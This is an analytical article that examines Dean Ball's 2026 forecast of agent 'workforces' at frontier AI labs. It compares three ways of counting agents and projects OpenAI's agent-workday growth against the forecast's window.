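# Dean Ball's forecast of AI "workforces" at frontier labs

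## What did Dean Ball forecast?

On February 5, 2026, the American policy analyst Dean W. Ball published *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay about the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence. Ball forecast that these companies would soon hand much of their own research and engineering to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human help. The leading American companies each had a workforce in the single-digit thousands, he wrote, and "within a year or two" agents would raise that figure to tens of thousands and then to hundreds of thousands. The agents' only objective would be to make themselves smarter, so the forecast bears on whether AI will improve faster once AI does the research.

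Ball was a senior adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where, according to his *Biography*, he was the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 program for AI. In August 2025 he became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank (*Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow*, 2025). He held that post when he wrote the forecast for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

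Five months later, on July 6, 2026, Ball joined OpenAI, one of the companies he had written about, as Head of Strategic Futures. In *That Untravell'd World*, he said that his team would shape the company's policy on recursive self-improvement, among other matters, and that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter. He still had the job in November, when OpenAI published his lecture *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He was an outsider when he made the forecast, but he would now be assessing it as an employee of a company whose progress it describes.

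### Labs, agents and compute

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it gets better at predicting text or completing tasks. This takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. A lab uses compute to train its main models, to run the many smaller experiments that come before them, and to run the trained models, so every AI agent working in a lab takes up some of it.

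An agent can do more than a chatbot between one human message and the next. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, says that a chatbot answers questions, while a person can delegate a multi-step task to an agent, which inspects files, runs commands and creates or changes documents by itself. If a training run crashes overnight, a chatbot can suggest likely causes, but an agent can read the error logs, correct the faulty line of code, restart the run and leave a note for the researcher. It can also start other agents, called subagents, to work on parts of the problem at the same time.

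Research automation is the transfer of a lab's research and engineering tasks from people to agents like these. Its most advanced form is recursive self-improvement, the phrase in Ball's title. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic defines this as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Ball's numbers could come true well before that point, since a lab might run a hundred thousand agents while people still chose every research direction.

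### What research staff do all day

AI researchers are highly paid, but Ball described their work as mostly a "grinding pursuit" of small gains: making complicated software run more efficiently, designing and testing experiments in how to train a model, and building the interfaces through which people use it. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* similarly describes staff who adjust settings, run thousands of tests and compare the outputs.

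Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would help a model learn faster. She writes the code for the new mix and trains two small models, one with it and one without. She compares them on a set of test questions, which somebody also has to write. If the new mix does better, she looks for bugs that might explain the result, repeats the comparison on larger models and argues for including the change in the next big training run. OpenAI described much the same steps in *Research acceleration* (2026) and pointed out that a failure at any step can hold up the rest.

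Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that O\*NET, the standard American catalogue of occupations, is far too vague to track AI research. For example, it lists one of a computer scientist's tasks as "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing the results, and communicating the findings. OpenAI has since applied this breakdown to its own staff. Writing code belongs mainly to the building phase, so an agent that writes all of a lab's code has taken over only part of the job.

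It is also unclear who counts as part of the research workforce. Ball observed that research and engineering overlap so much in practice that OpenAI gives people in both the title "Member of the Technical Staff". When OpenAI reports figures per "researcher", it means anyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A lab's starting headcount, before agents are included, can therefore vary a good deal depending on whom it counts.

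### The wording of the forecast

Ball wrote in the essay's opening paragraph that the effective "workforces" of each frontier lab would grow from "the single-digit thousands" to "tens of thousands, and then hundreds of ...". He gave no figure for any particular lab, no probability, and no date for the first step. Ball's own list of posts and the Foundation's copy both date the essay February 5, 2026, so "a year or two" ends between February 2027 and February 2028. The natural reading is that both steps happen by the later date. Because the forecast covers each frontier lab, one lab with a vast fleet of agents would not be enough to satisfy it.

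Ball also made a claim about the present, but its wording differs between the two published versions of the essay. The version on his own site opens by saying that the major labs "have begun automating large fractions of their research and engineering operations". The Foundation for American Innovation's copy of *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) has "will have begun", which puts the start in the future. The rest of the text fits the version on Ball's site better. Two paragraphs later, in both versions, he writes that automation "in some important sense" is already happening. He ends by expecting it to begin "in earnest" during 2026. He seems to have thought that the labs had made a real start by February and that most of the growth lay ahead.

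He expected the public to see little of this automation, which he wrote would take place "almost entirely behind closed doors" and would not arrive as one recognizable event. That is because a lab can use a model for its own research long before selling it. According to the summary of an interview with him, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, the most consequential decisions about internal use will increasingly come before any public release, so rules that apply only when a company releases a product will not cover them.

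### Three ways to count an "effective workforce"

Ball never explained how to combine agents and people in one count. A human employee is easy to count because she has one contract and works roughly the same hours every week. An agent may exist for four minutes or four days, and one researcher may have a dozen open at once. The phrase "effective workforce" fits at least three ways of counting.

The simplest way to measure the workforce is to add the human staff to the number of agents running at a given moment. Labs can already do this. OpenAI tracks how many of its researchers run four or more agents at once, and it includes subagents in the daily peaks. An agent that starts nine others therefore counts as ten agents, rather than the one the researcher started.

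A lab could also measure running time by adding up the hours that all its agents run in a day and dividing by eight, the length of a standard working day. OpenAI calls each eight hours of running time an agent-workday. This measure smooths out peaks, so ten agents that run for 48 minutes each count as one agent-workday. But it still measures activity rather than results, so an hour an agent spends on a hopeless approach counts as much as an hour in which it finds a serious bug.

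The most demanding method is to judge the agents by their results, estimating how many human researchers the lab would need to do the same work without them. This number matters most for the pace of AI progress, but log files don't contain it.

The three can be far apart. In a hypothetical lab with 2,000 research staff, 20,000 agents are running at the busiest moment of the day. Most of these finish quickly, and the agents log 48,000 hours over the whole day. The staff throw away much of what the agents produce and spend time checking the rest. Without agents, the lab would have needed 1,000 more researchers to get the same results.

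| Reading | Calculation | Effective workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Head count | 2,000 staff + 20,000 agents at the peak | 22,000 |
| Running time | 2,000 staff + (48,000 hours ÷ 8) | 8,000 |
| Results | 2,000 staff + 1,000 researchers' worth of work | 3,000 |

On the same Tuesday, this lab's workforce is already in the tens of thousands by head count, the first step in Ball's forecast, but still in the single-digit thousands when measured by running time or results.

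Head count is not always the highest of the three measures. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, against 40 for a person, so it works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees. If the same lab kept 10,000 agents running day and night, its workforce would be 12,000 by head count and 44,000 by running time. If each agent also achieved as much in an hour as a researcher does in two, the workforce would be 86,000 by results. The ratios between the three measures are not fixed, so a reader can infer little about two of them from the third.

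In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, a measure of running time. Fortune's summary of Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) said that agents "do three days work" for every one that the human researchers do, which most people would take as a statement about results. In *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Jungco (2026) explained to readers of eWeek why hours of running time are not the same as days of human research.

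### Which reading fits, and what would settle it

Ball's language mostly suggests a head count. He called the agents "staff", the majority of whom would "neither sleep nor eat nor use the bathroom", and he wrote of "hundred-thousand-strong workforces". His starting figure, the single-digit thousands, looks like a count of employees. He also described OpenAI's plans in terms of hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns", which again treats agents as individuals. But he also used the word "effective", which economists normally use for labor adjusted for how much it produces, and the quotation marks around "workforces" suggest that he did not mean the comparison with employees too literally. The head-count reading still fits his language better, and it is also the easiest one for the labs to meet.

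On that reading, the forecast comes true if, by early February 2028, every major American frontier lab has hundreds of thousands of people and agents doing research and engineering at the same time. Strictly, "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, though "hundred-thousand-strong" suggests that Ball would have accepted about 100,000. The forecast fails if any major lab still has only tens of thousands. A fair scorer would require the number to last over ordinary working weeks, because a lab could technically meet the forecast by running 100,000 trivial agents for one minute. The scorer would also have to exclude agents that serve customers or help other departments. This complicates the count because agents have spread well beyond research. Johnston and colleagues found that the typical OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November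 2025.

Running time gives a stricter test that is also easy to calculate. A lab with 5,000 research and engineering staff reaches 10,000, the bottom of Ball's first step, when its agents log one agent-workday for every human workday. It needs 19 agent-workdays per human workday to reach 100,000, and 39 to reach 200,000. Smaller labs need higher ratios. A lab with 2,000 staff needs 49 to reach 100,000. If a lab published this ratio and the size of its research staff, anyone could score the forecast.

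The forecast is hardest to meet if it is read as a claim about results. Each lab would then have to do as much research as a staff of hundreds of thousands of people could. No AI company has ever employed that many researchers, so there is no example to compare with. The evidence would have to be indirect: how much time agents save on particular tasks, how often people must step in, and whether the models improve faster. The number of agents could easily grow as forecast without research output keeping up. Ball allowed for this, since he treated the growth in numbers as close to settled and its effect on the pace of progress as uncertain.

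On any of the three readings, the labs hold the records that would show whether the forecast came true, so outsiders have to rely on what the labs report. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published on February 12, 2026, Ball argued that independent private bodies, under federal oversight, should address this problem by checking the labs' claims about safety and security. OpenAI's September figures have since provided some of this information, but OpenAI published them voluntarily and chose the measures itself.

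## What did the forecast rest on?

Like other outsiders, Ball had to rely largely on what the labs said about themselves. His essay contains no estimate of how many agents a lab could run and no calculation behind "hundreds of thousands". Instead, Ball asked readers to join him in assuming that "substantial automation of AI research is a near-term possibility". He listed four propositions that, in his view, made the assumption reasonable:

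1. AI research and engineering consist substantially of work such as optimizing software, running training experiments and building interfaces.
2. A great deal of this work is reducible to software engineering.
3. AI models are not yet geniuses, but they are reaching quite high levels of human competence.
4. Lab leaders and staff are serious when they call research automation a near-term goal, and research staff are telling the truth when they say that AI already writes a large fraction of their code.

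He concluded that automated AI research "of some form or another will happen soon". He did not argue the point at length because he thought events had largely settled the 2024 debates about what AI could do. But even if all four propositions are true, they support only automation of "some form or another", which could mean a lab with 3,000 employees and 500 agents. The forecast of hundreds of thousands of agents at every frontier lab within two years also depends on how many agents the labs could run and how many they would want.

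### OpenAI's interns

Ball's only outside support for a number of that size was OpenAI's announced plans, which he did not describe quite accurately. He wrote that OpenAI envisioned "hundreds of thousands of automated research 'interns'" within about nine months and a fully automated workforce in about two years.

In a livestream on October 28, OpenAI (2025) set two goals, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also posted on X. By September 2026 the company wanted an automated AI research intern "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (the chips on which labs train and run their models). Its goal for March 2028 was "a true automated AI researcher". Ball appears to have converted the number of GPUs in the first goal into a number of interns.

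The two numbers can differ a lot in either direction. A frontier model is too large for the memory of one chip, so each running copy needs a group of chips. An automated intern also needs chips for its experiments, since testing a new mix of training data means training models on it. But one copy of the model can serve many agents at once by processing their requests in batches. Suppose a lab sets aside 200,000 chips for automated research and uses half of them for experiments. If each copy of the model needs 20 of the remaining chips, the lab can run 5,000 copies. That gives it 20,000 interns if each copy serves four agents, or 250,000 if each serves 50.

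A lab could also have very few agents. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in the OpenAI livestream that for problems that really matter, such as scientific breakthroughs, people should be willing to use "entire data centers". A lab that followed this advice could use 100,000 chips on a handful of agents that think for a very long time.

One phrase in the livestream does favor Ball's reading. Pachocki spoke of "quite capable AI research interns", in the plural, which would speed up OpenAI's researchers by using a significant amount of compute. He did not say how many, though, and a few minutes later Altman described the same goal as "an intern-level AI research assistant". Altman used the phrase "hundreds of thousands" when guessing how many people work in a data center's supply chain.

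Journalists who covered the event took the goal to be a level of skill. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, wrote of one "intern-level research assistant". The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described a system with "research intern" capabilities, and The Information reported much the same. Pachocki confirmed this reading two months after Ball's essay, in Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). He distinguished an intern from a full researcher by how long it can work mostly on its own and how specific its tasks must be. A single agent could meet that standard. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the goal, it again defined an intern by the tasks the system could do.

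Ball also miscounted the months until September, which was seven months away when he published, not nine. That error is harmless, but his account of the 2028 goal is more of a problem. He turned OpenAI's "true automated AI researcher" into "a fully automated workforce", and the target date of March 2028 falls a month after the forecast's window closes. If OpenAI kept exactly to its schedule, the hundreds of thousands of agents in the forecast would have to be mostly intern-level. He also left out the company's caveats, including Altman's statement on the OpenAI livestream, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before."

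The livestream contained a better argument for Ball's number, although he did not use it. Altman said that the price of a given level of AI ability had fallen about 40-fold a year over the last few years, and Pachocki expected the cost of automating research to keep falling too. If an agent of fixed ability needs a fortieth of the compute after a year, a lab with 2,500 agents could then run 100,000 on the same chips. In practice, a lab would probably use much of the freed compute for more capable agents, which need more of it. But it would also be buying chips, and Ball expected each lab to have hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips soon. In February 2026, it was plausible that the labs would have enough hardware for hundreds of thousands of agents within two years, even though OpenAI had not promised them.

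### Were the labs serious?

According to Ball, agents that build their own successors were "an explicit and public milestone on the roadmap of every frontier AI lab". This was accurate for OpenAI, where Altman called the automated researcher "the core thrust of our research program". The other labs' public statements were vaguer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) collected several of them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". Transformer reported that Google DeepMind had by then announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for improving algorithms, including those used to train the models it runs on.

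Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a more specific timeline for a narrower prediction. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That could happen at a lab where people still chose and interpreted every experiment. Hassabis and Amodei both clearly expected AI to take over much of their own companies' work, so Ball had good reason to think them serious. But neither statement included a number of agents, and only OpenAI's goals had firm dates.

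### How much code was AI writing?

Lab staff were saying what Ball reported. A week before the essay, Nolan (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. Cherny said he had not made even small edits by hand for more than two months. He had submitted 49 pull requests (batches of changes to shared code) in two days, all written by Claude. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon said AI also wrote 100 percent of his code.

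Company-wide figures were lower and sometimes differed. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) reported Anthropic's figure for the software behind new versions of its model. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that coding agents wrote about half of its code, which its engineers then reviewed, according to Computer Weekly.

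| Code | Share written by AI | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Boris Cherny's own | 100% | Cherny |
| All of Anthropic | "pretty much 100%" | Cherny |
| All of Anthropic | 70–90% | An Anthropic spokesperson |
| Software behind new versions of Claude | More than 90% | Anthropic |
| Alphabet | About 50% | Ashkenazi |
| Microsoft | About 30% | Satya Nadella, chief executive, in April 2025 |
| Python functions on GitHub, United States | About 29% | A study in *Science*, January 2026 |

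The two figures for all of Anthropic may differ because people counted different things. If an agent writes a line and an engineer then corrects it, the line could be counted as either's work. As Nolan pointed out, people in the industry also have a motive to hype their own tools. Even so, the lowest figure for any frontier lab in the table is about half, which is "a large fraction". Ball's claim about code is therefore the best supported part of his case.

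It is also easy to overinterpret, because writing code is only part of a researcher's job and checking the result uses up some of the time saved. Honest people can also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026), a research group that tests what AI systems can do, pointed out that people in its early 2025 experiment overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. An error of that size could make a 20 percent loss of time feel like a 20 percent gain.

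The experiment was old by the time Ball wrote, and an attempt to repeat it produced unreliable data. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR thought AI probably sped developers up more than it had a year earlier, but it did not trust the new data enough to say by how much. The refusals suggest that developers found the tools valuable, which fits what lab staff were saying, but nobody had a good measurement of the time saved.

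### A model that helped create itself

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) called the new model the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". The team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Ball's essay, published the same day, does not mention OpenAI's claim.

For example, researchers used Codex to monitor the training run, track patterns in it and propose fixes. Engineers used it to trace a bug in how the system assembled the text that the model reads. One researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model got done per user instruction, and the model did nearly all the work of answering. It devised simple text searches for signs such as clarifying questions and annoyed replies, ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report.

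Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called the headline "Codex built itself" an overstatement, because some other software companies were using AI in similar ways. The correction is fair, since OpenAI did not report that the model had decided what its successor should be or how to train it. But OpenAI's announcement does support Ball on the more modest point that, by February 2026, the company's agents were already doing work around experiments as well as writing code for them.

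### How much of AI research is software?

Ball imagined a lab with 1,000 research and engineering staff, of whom 800 look for gains from existing methods and 200 look for new ones. He thought a huge amount of what both groups do could be described as "writing code" and "engineering software". That description is true but not much help in identifying which parts of the work AI can take over because, as Epoch AI pointed out, almost everything in an AI engineer's job could be said to involve software.

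Epoch AI's taxonomy, published four months after Ball's essay, divides AI research into six phases and more than sixty tasks. The work Ball listed falls mostly under designing research, building code and datasets, and running experiments. Building is the phase closest to ordinary software engineering. In the taxonomy, running experiments consists of watching training runs and fixing problems as they emerge, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service for customers stable. Engineers do all of this through software, but they may also have to judge whether a run that has started behaving strangely will recover by itself or is wasting a million dollars' worth of compute.

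The fit is worst for the phase Epoch AI calls "decide", which covers choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. Ball's list of research work omits these decisions, although he returned to them later in the essay. Telling colleagues about findings is not software engineering either. Counting tasks doesn't measure the share of the work that is software engineering, since one task may take an hour a month and another most of the week. But it does show that it is safer to say "a great deal" of the work is software engineering than to say all of it is.

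The taxonomy also helps interpret claims about AI-written code. Epoch AI rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises. An engineer could truthfully say that AI writes 100 percent of her code at either level, but she could oversee many more agents at level 4. Epoch AI called its ratings quite subjective. It also warned that future AI might not need some tasks that humans do, such as writing memos that summarize results.

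Data on how OpenAI's researchers used agents fit Ball's description, with the same exception. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's phases, research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January 2026, just before the essay. High-level planning was a minimal share even in August. The data measure the text that agents produced rather than how researchers spent their time, so they show where researchers found agents most useful but not what fraction of the whole job was code.

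For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers about which parts of their work AI could take over. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they expected near-term automation to focus on coding. Ball treats research as software, which works well for the part of the job that researchers already expected to hand over first. It gives much less reason to think the rest would follow within two years.

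### How competent were the models?

Ball was right that scepticism about AI coding had become harder to defend. In 2025, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, told Transformer that AI models were "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering tasks autonomously. By January 2026, Cherny was submitting more than 20 batches of AI-written changes a day.

There was less evidence outside coding. Chan and colleagues noted that existing benchmarks mainly test software engineering and mostly leave out generating research ideas and choosing between them. When they wrote, in March 2026, the best model succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert programmer an hour and ten minutes, but research projects last weeks or months.

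In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 described strong capabilities in software engineering and multi-step research. But in a risk report that month, Anthropic judged that the model could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. A lab also has a reason to stress a model's capabilities when selling it and its limits when arguing that it is safe. "Quite high levels of human competence" was a reasonable description of how the best models handled a well-defined programming task, but a stretch for the job of even a junior researcher.

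Ball conceded two weaknesses. The first was that models had problems with reliability and quality when they ran experiments over several days. Long tasks are much harder because the risk of failure accumulates. As a rough calculation, if an agent has an 80 percent chance of getting through each 70-minute stretch, and any failure ruins the whole task, it has about a 21 percent chance of getting through an eight-hour day and about a 1 percent chance of getting through three. Real agents do better because they can notice and fix mistakes, but they have to do so reliably before anyone can leave them alone with a long experiment. Models showed a similar weakness in an earlier test, METR's set of research engineering problems called RE-Bench. Transformer reported that the models of 2025 beat human experts for the first two hours and then fell behind.

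Ball thought that models were even worse at coming up with interesting hypotheses and research agendas, where "they often fall down altogether". There was some evidence that this was too harsh. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. But picking the better of two ideas is easier than coming up with one. Pachocki told Unsupervised Learning that OpenAI had received "some minor but I think quite impactful ideas" from GPT-5.2 Pro, a model that predates Ball's essay, but that these were very small compared with what he expected.

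Ball did not think that a lack of original ideas would stop automation. He suggested that a brilliant researcher could use "an army of automated junior researchers" to test her ideas in countless variations. This is close to what OpenAI meant by an intern, and it explains how a lab might find work for very many agents that have no research agenda of their own. But testing all those variations requires chips, and Ball accepted that if compute stayed scarce, people would still have to argue over who got it. He thought this would be much harder to automate than coding. A lab with enough hardware for 200,000 agents could therefore still choose to run far fewer, because its researchers would rather use the chips for larger experiments.

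## How large had the AI workforces become by late 2026?

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. If the company had 2,000 research staff, an illustrative figure, its agents ran for as many hours as 11,400 full-time employees would work. OpenAI had probably taken the first step in Ball's forecast, from single-digit thousands to tens of thousands, if measured by running time, but probably not if measured by the average number of agents running at once. If growth continued at its late-2026 pace, OpenAI would reach 100,000 in the spring of 2027, but it would have to give its research agents a much larger share of its compute.

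### What OpenAI measured

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. It defined an intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The same announcement contained the first useful data on the size of the workforce. Before June, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco converted this to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, or about one agent running around the clock. OpenAI's research tools were changing quickly, so its figures cover most but not all agent use, and the true ratio may have been a little higher.

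OpenAI also calculated the dollar value of its researchers' AI use, based on the list price outside developers pay per token (a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes). By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth.

Agents appear to have taken over some work from people. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. Colleagues told OpenAI that agents were very good at this kind of troubleshooting.

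OpenAI published a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on November 18. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarized its main figures. In October, agents ran for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the peak of an average day.

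### Are the two ratios comparable?

OpenAI seems to have used slightly different denominators in its two reports. In September it compared the agents' total running time with the research organization's total labor, and in November it gave an average per researcher for October. The two ratios are the same if every researcher works one eight-hour day on each day that OpenAI counted. They differ if the October average includes weekends or leaves out staff who don't use agents.

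If OpenAI averaged the October figure over all seven days of the week but its researchers worked five, each human workday would correspond to 7/5 as much agent time, and the figure would be 8.0 in September's units. If OpenAI instead averaged only over people who used agents, and they made up 80 percent of the research organization, the average over everyone would be 4.6. Both numbers are well above the 3.1 of mid-August, so agents' running time clearly grew, but how fast is less clear.

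As a rough check, the elevenfold increase implies that the ratio started at about 0.5, which fits OpenAI's statement in September that before June, agents ran for less time than people worked. The rest of this section treats the two ratios as comparable, except where it tests what happens if they are not.

### Spending grew faster than running time

From mid-August to mid-October, running time per researcher rose from 3.1 to 5.7 agent-workdays, a rate of doubling every 2.3 months. Other measures of agent use at OpenAI grew about twice as fast.

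| Measure at OpenAI | Period | Increase | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text produced by agents, median in the research department | November 2025 – June 2026 | 56-fold | 1.2 months |
| Median spending at list prices | Mid-August – October 2026 | 4-fold | 1 month |
| Running time per researcher | Mid-August – October 2026 | 1.8-fold | 2.3 months |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, which found that use had grown more in the research department than in any other. Use in engineering rose 27-fold over the same months.

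The spending figures agree with an earlier Epoch AI estimate, which its *Data Insights* page dates October 5. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted a growth curve to OpenAI's September data using a breakpoint fit, which allows the growth rate to change partway through. The monthly doubling applies only to the most recent stretch. Six weeks after the estimate, OpenAI's November report put median spending at $2,400. That was four times the August level after about two months, consistent with monthly doubling.

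But Emberson's estimate doesn't measure growth in the number of agents. If the median researcher's bill quadrupled while average running time did not quite double, an hour of agent time probably became more expensive. Researchers may have moved to models with a higher price per token, or given their agents more text to read. Or the typical researcher may have been catching up with the heaviest users, which would make the median rise faster than the total. Ball forecast a number of workers, so running time is the better guide, and it gives a later date.

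Growth has also come in jumps. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described OpenAI's September chart as showing median spending flat at roughly $150 to $165 a day into July, then leaping to about $600. Willison guessed that researchers had gained access to a new model. If so, a doubling time calculated across the jump partly reflects how often OpenAI releases a better model to its own staff. Running time also grew somewhat unevenly. It rose from less than one agent-workday per human workday at the end of May to 3.1 in mid-August, doubling at least every month and a half, and then its growth slowed.

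### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has published a similar ratio, though for the whole company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the hours of interactive AI agents outnumbered those of employees by 6 to 1. That is nearly twice OpenAI's ratio for the same month. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's figure includes people who sell products or process contracts, and the word "interactive" suggests that it leaves out agents running in automated pipelines.

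At a ratio of 6 to 1, a company's workforce by running time is seven times its staff, so any company with more than about 1,430 employees would have passed 10,000. If everyone in the company counts, Anthropic had very likely reached the tens of thousands by August. Ball's forecast was about research and engineering, and Anthropic's ratio for those staff alone could be higher or lower than 6.

The number of agents at Google is harder to estimate. Its parent company's finance chief had said by early 2026 that coding agents wrote about half of its code, but the number of agents can't be calculated from that share. A thousand agents that each write a long program could produce the same share as ten thousand that each fix one line. The share also excludes agents that watch training runs or analyze results. Ball forecast hundreds of thousands of agents at each frontier lab, so his forecast can't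 be fully scored without a count from Google.

### Converting hours into workers

Calculating the size of OpenAI's AI workforce from its ratio requires the size of its research organization, which its September report omitted. The best available guide is Ball's starting figure, the single-digit thousands, but that figure describes a lab's whole workforce. The table therefore shows three possible sizes for the research organization, each at October's rate of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher.

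| Research staff | Agent-workdays per day | Workforce by running time | Agents running at an average moment | Workforce by head count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,700 | 6,700 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| 2,000 | 11,400 | 13,400 | 3,800 | 5,800 |
| 5,000 | 28,500 | 33,500 | 9,500 | 14,500 |

An agent that runs around the clock works three eight-hour shifts a day, so 3,800 such agents complete 11,400 agent-workdays daily. OpenAI passes 10,000 by running time if it has at least about 1,500 research staff, but it needs about 3,450 staff to pass 10,000 by the average number of agents running at once.

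The head count would be higher at busy times. If the 2,000-person lab's agents ran only during an eight-hour working day, 11,400 would be running at once, and the workforce by head count would also be 13,400. The real peak probably lies between these extremes. Researchers start agents during the day, but one reason to use an agent is that it can work overnight. OpenAI's figures on individual researchers' peaks don't show how many agents run at once across the lab, because one researcher may have ten agents open at 11 a.m. and another at midnight.

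There is only weak evidence on the third reading, results. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and that the median answer was 40 percent. Taken literally, 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without them. A research staff of 2,000 would then do the work of about 3,300, which is still in the single-digit thousands. The question was hypothetical, so the answers may not be very reliable, but they suggest that people who work with these agents would not count 5.7 agent-workdays as 5.7 extra researchers.

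### When would OpenAI reach 100,000?

A lab with 2,000 research staff would have a workforce of 100,000, measured by running time, once its agents log 49 agent-workdays per human workday. Rising from 5.7 to 49 takes 3.1 doublings, or about seven months at one doubling every 2.3 months. Counting from mid-October 2026, the lab would reach 100,000 in May 2027. It would reach 200,000, the strict minimum for "hundreds of thousands", one doubling later, in late July. Both dates fall well within the forecast's window, which closes in early February 2028.

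The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | 100,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Growth of median spending | January 2027 | February 2027 |
| 2.3 months | Growth of running time | May 2027 | July 2027 |
| 4 months | Hypothetical slowdown | October 2027 | March 2028 |
| 5.5 months | Growth of the world's capacity to run agents | March 2028 | August 2028 |

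Even if its growth slowed considerably, OpenAI would reach 100,000 before the window ends as long as running time doubled at least every five months. It would reach 200,000 if running time doubled at least every 3.8 months.

Uncertainty about the denominators changes the projected date by less than a year. If October's true ratio was 8.0 in September's units, running time was doubling every month and a half, and a 2,000-person lab would reach 100,000 in February 2027. If the ratio was 4.6, running time was doubling every 3.6 months, and the lab would reach 100,000 in late October 2027. Head count, the number of agents running at an average moment, is a more demanding test. The same lab had about 3,800 and would need 98,000. At 2.3 months per doubling, it would get there in early September 2027.

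These dates are only for OpenAI. Anthropic's August ratio suggests that it was not far behind, and may have been ahead, but one ratio isn't enough to calculate a growth rate. The forecast also requires Google DeepMind to reach the predicted level.

### What could break the trend?

The extrapolation is based on two measurements taken two months apart, and it assumes that an 8.6-fold increase will follow a 1.8-fold one. The obvious reason to doubt it is that compute is growing much more slowly. Running time that doubles every 2.3 months grows 38-fold in a year, but the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI, which combined chip sales with an index of how efficiently chips run models. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

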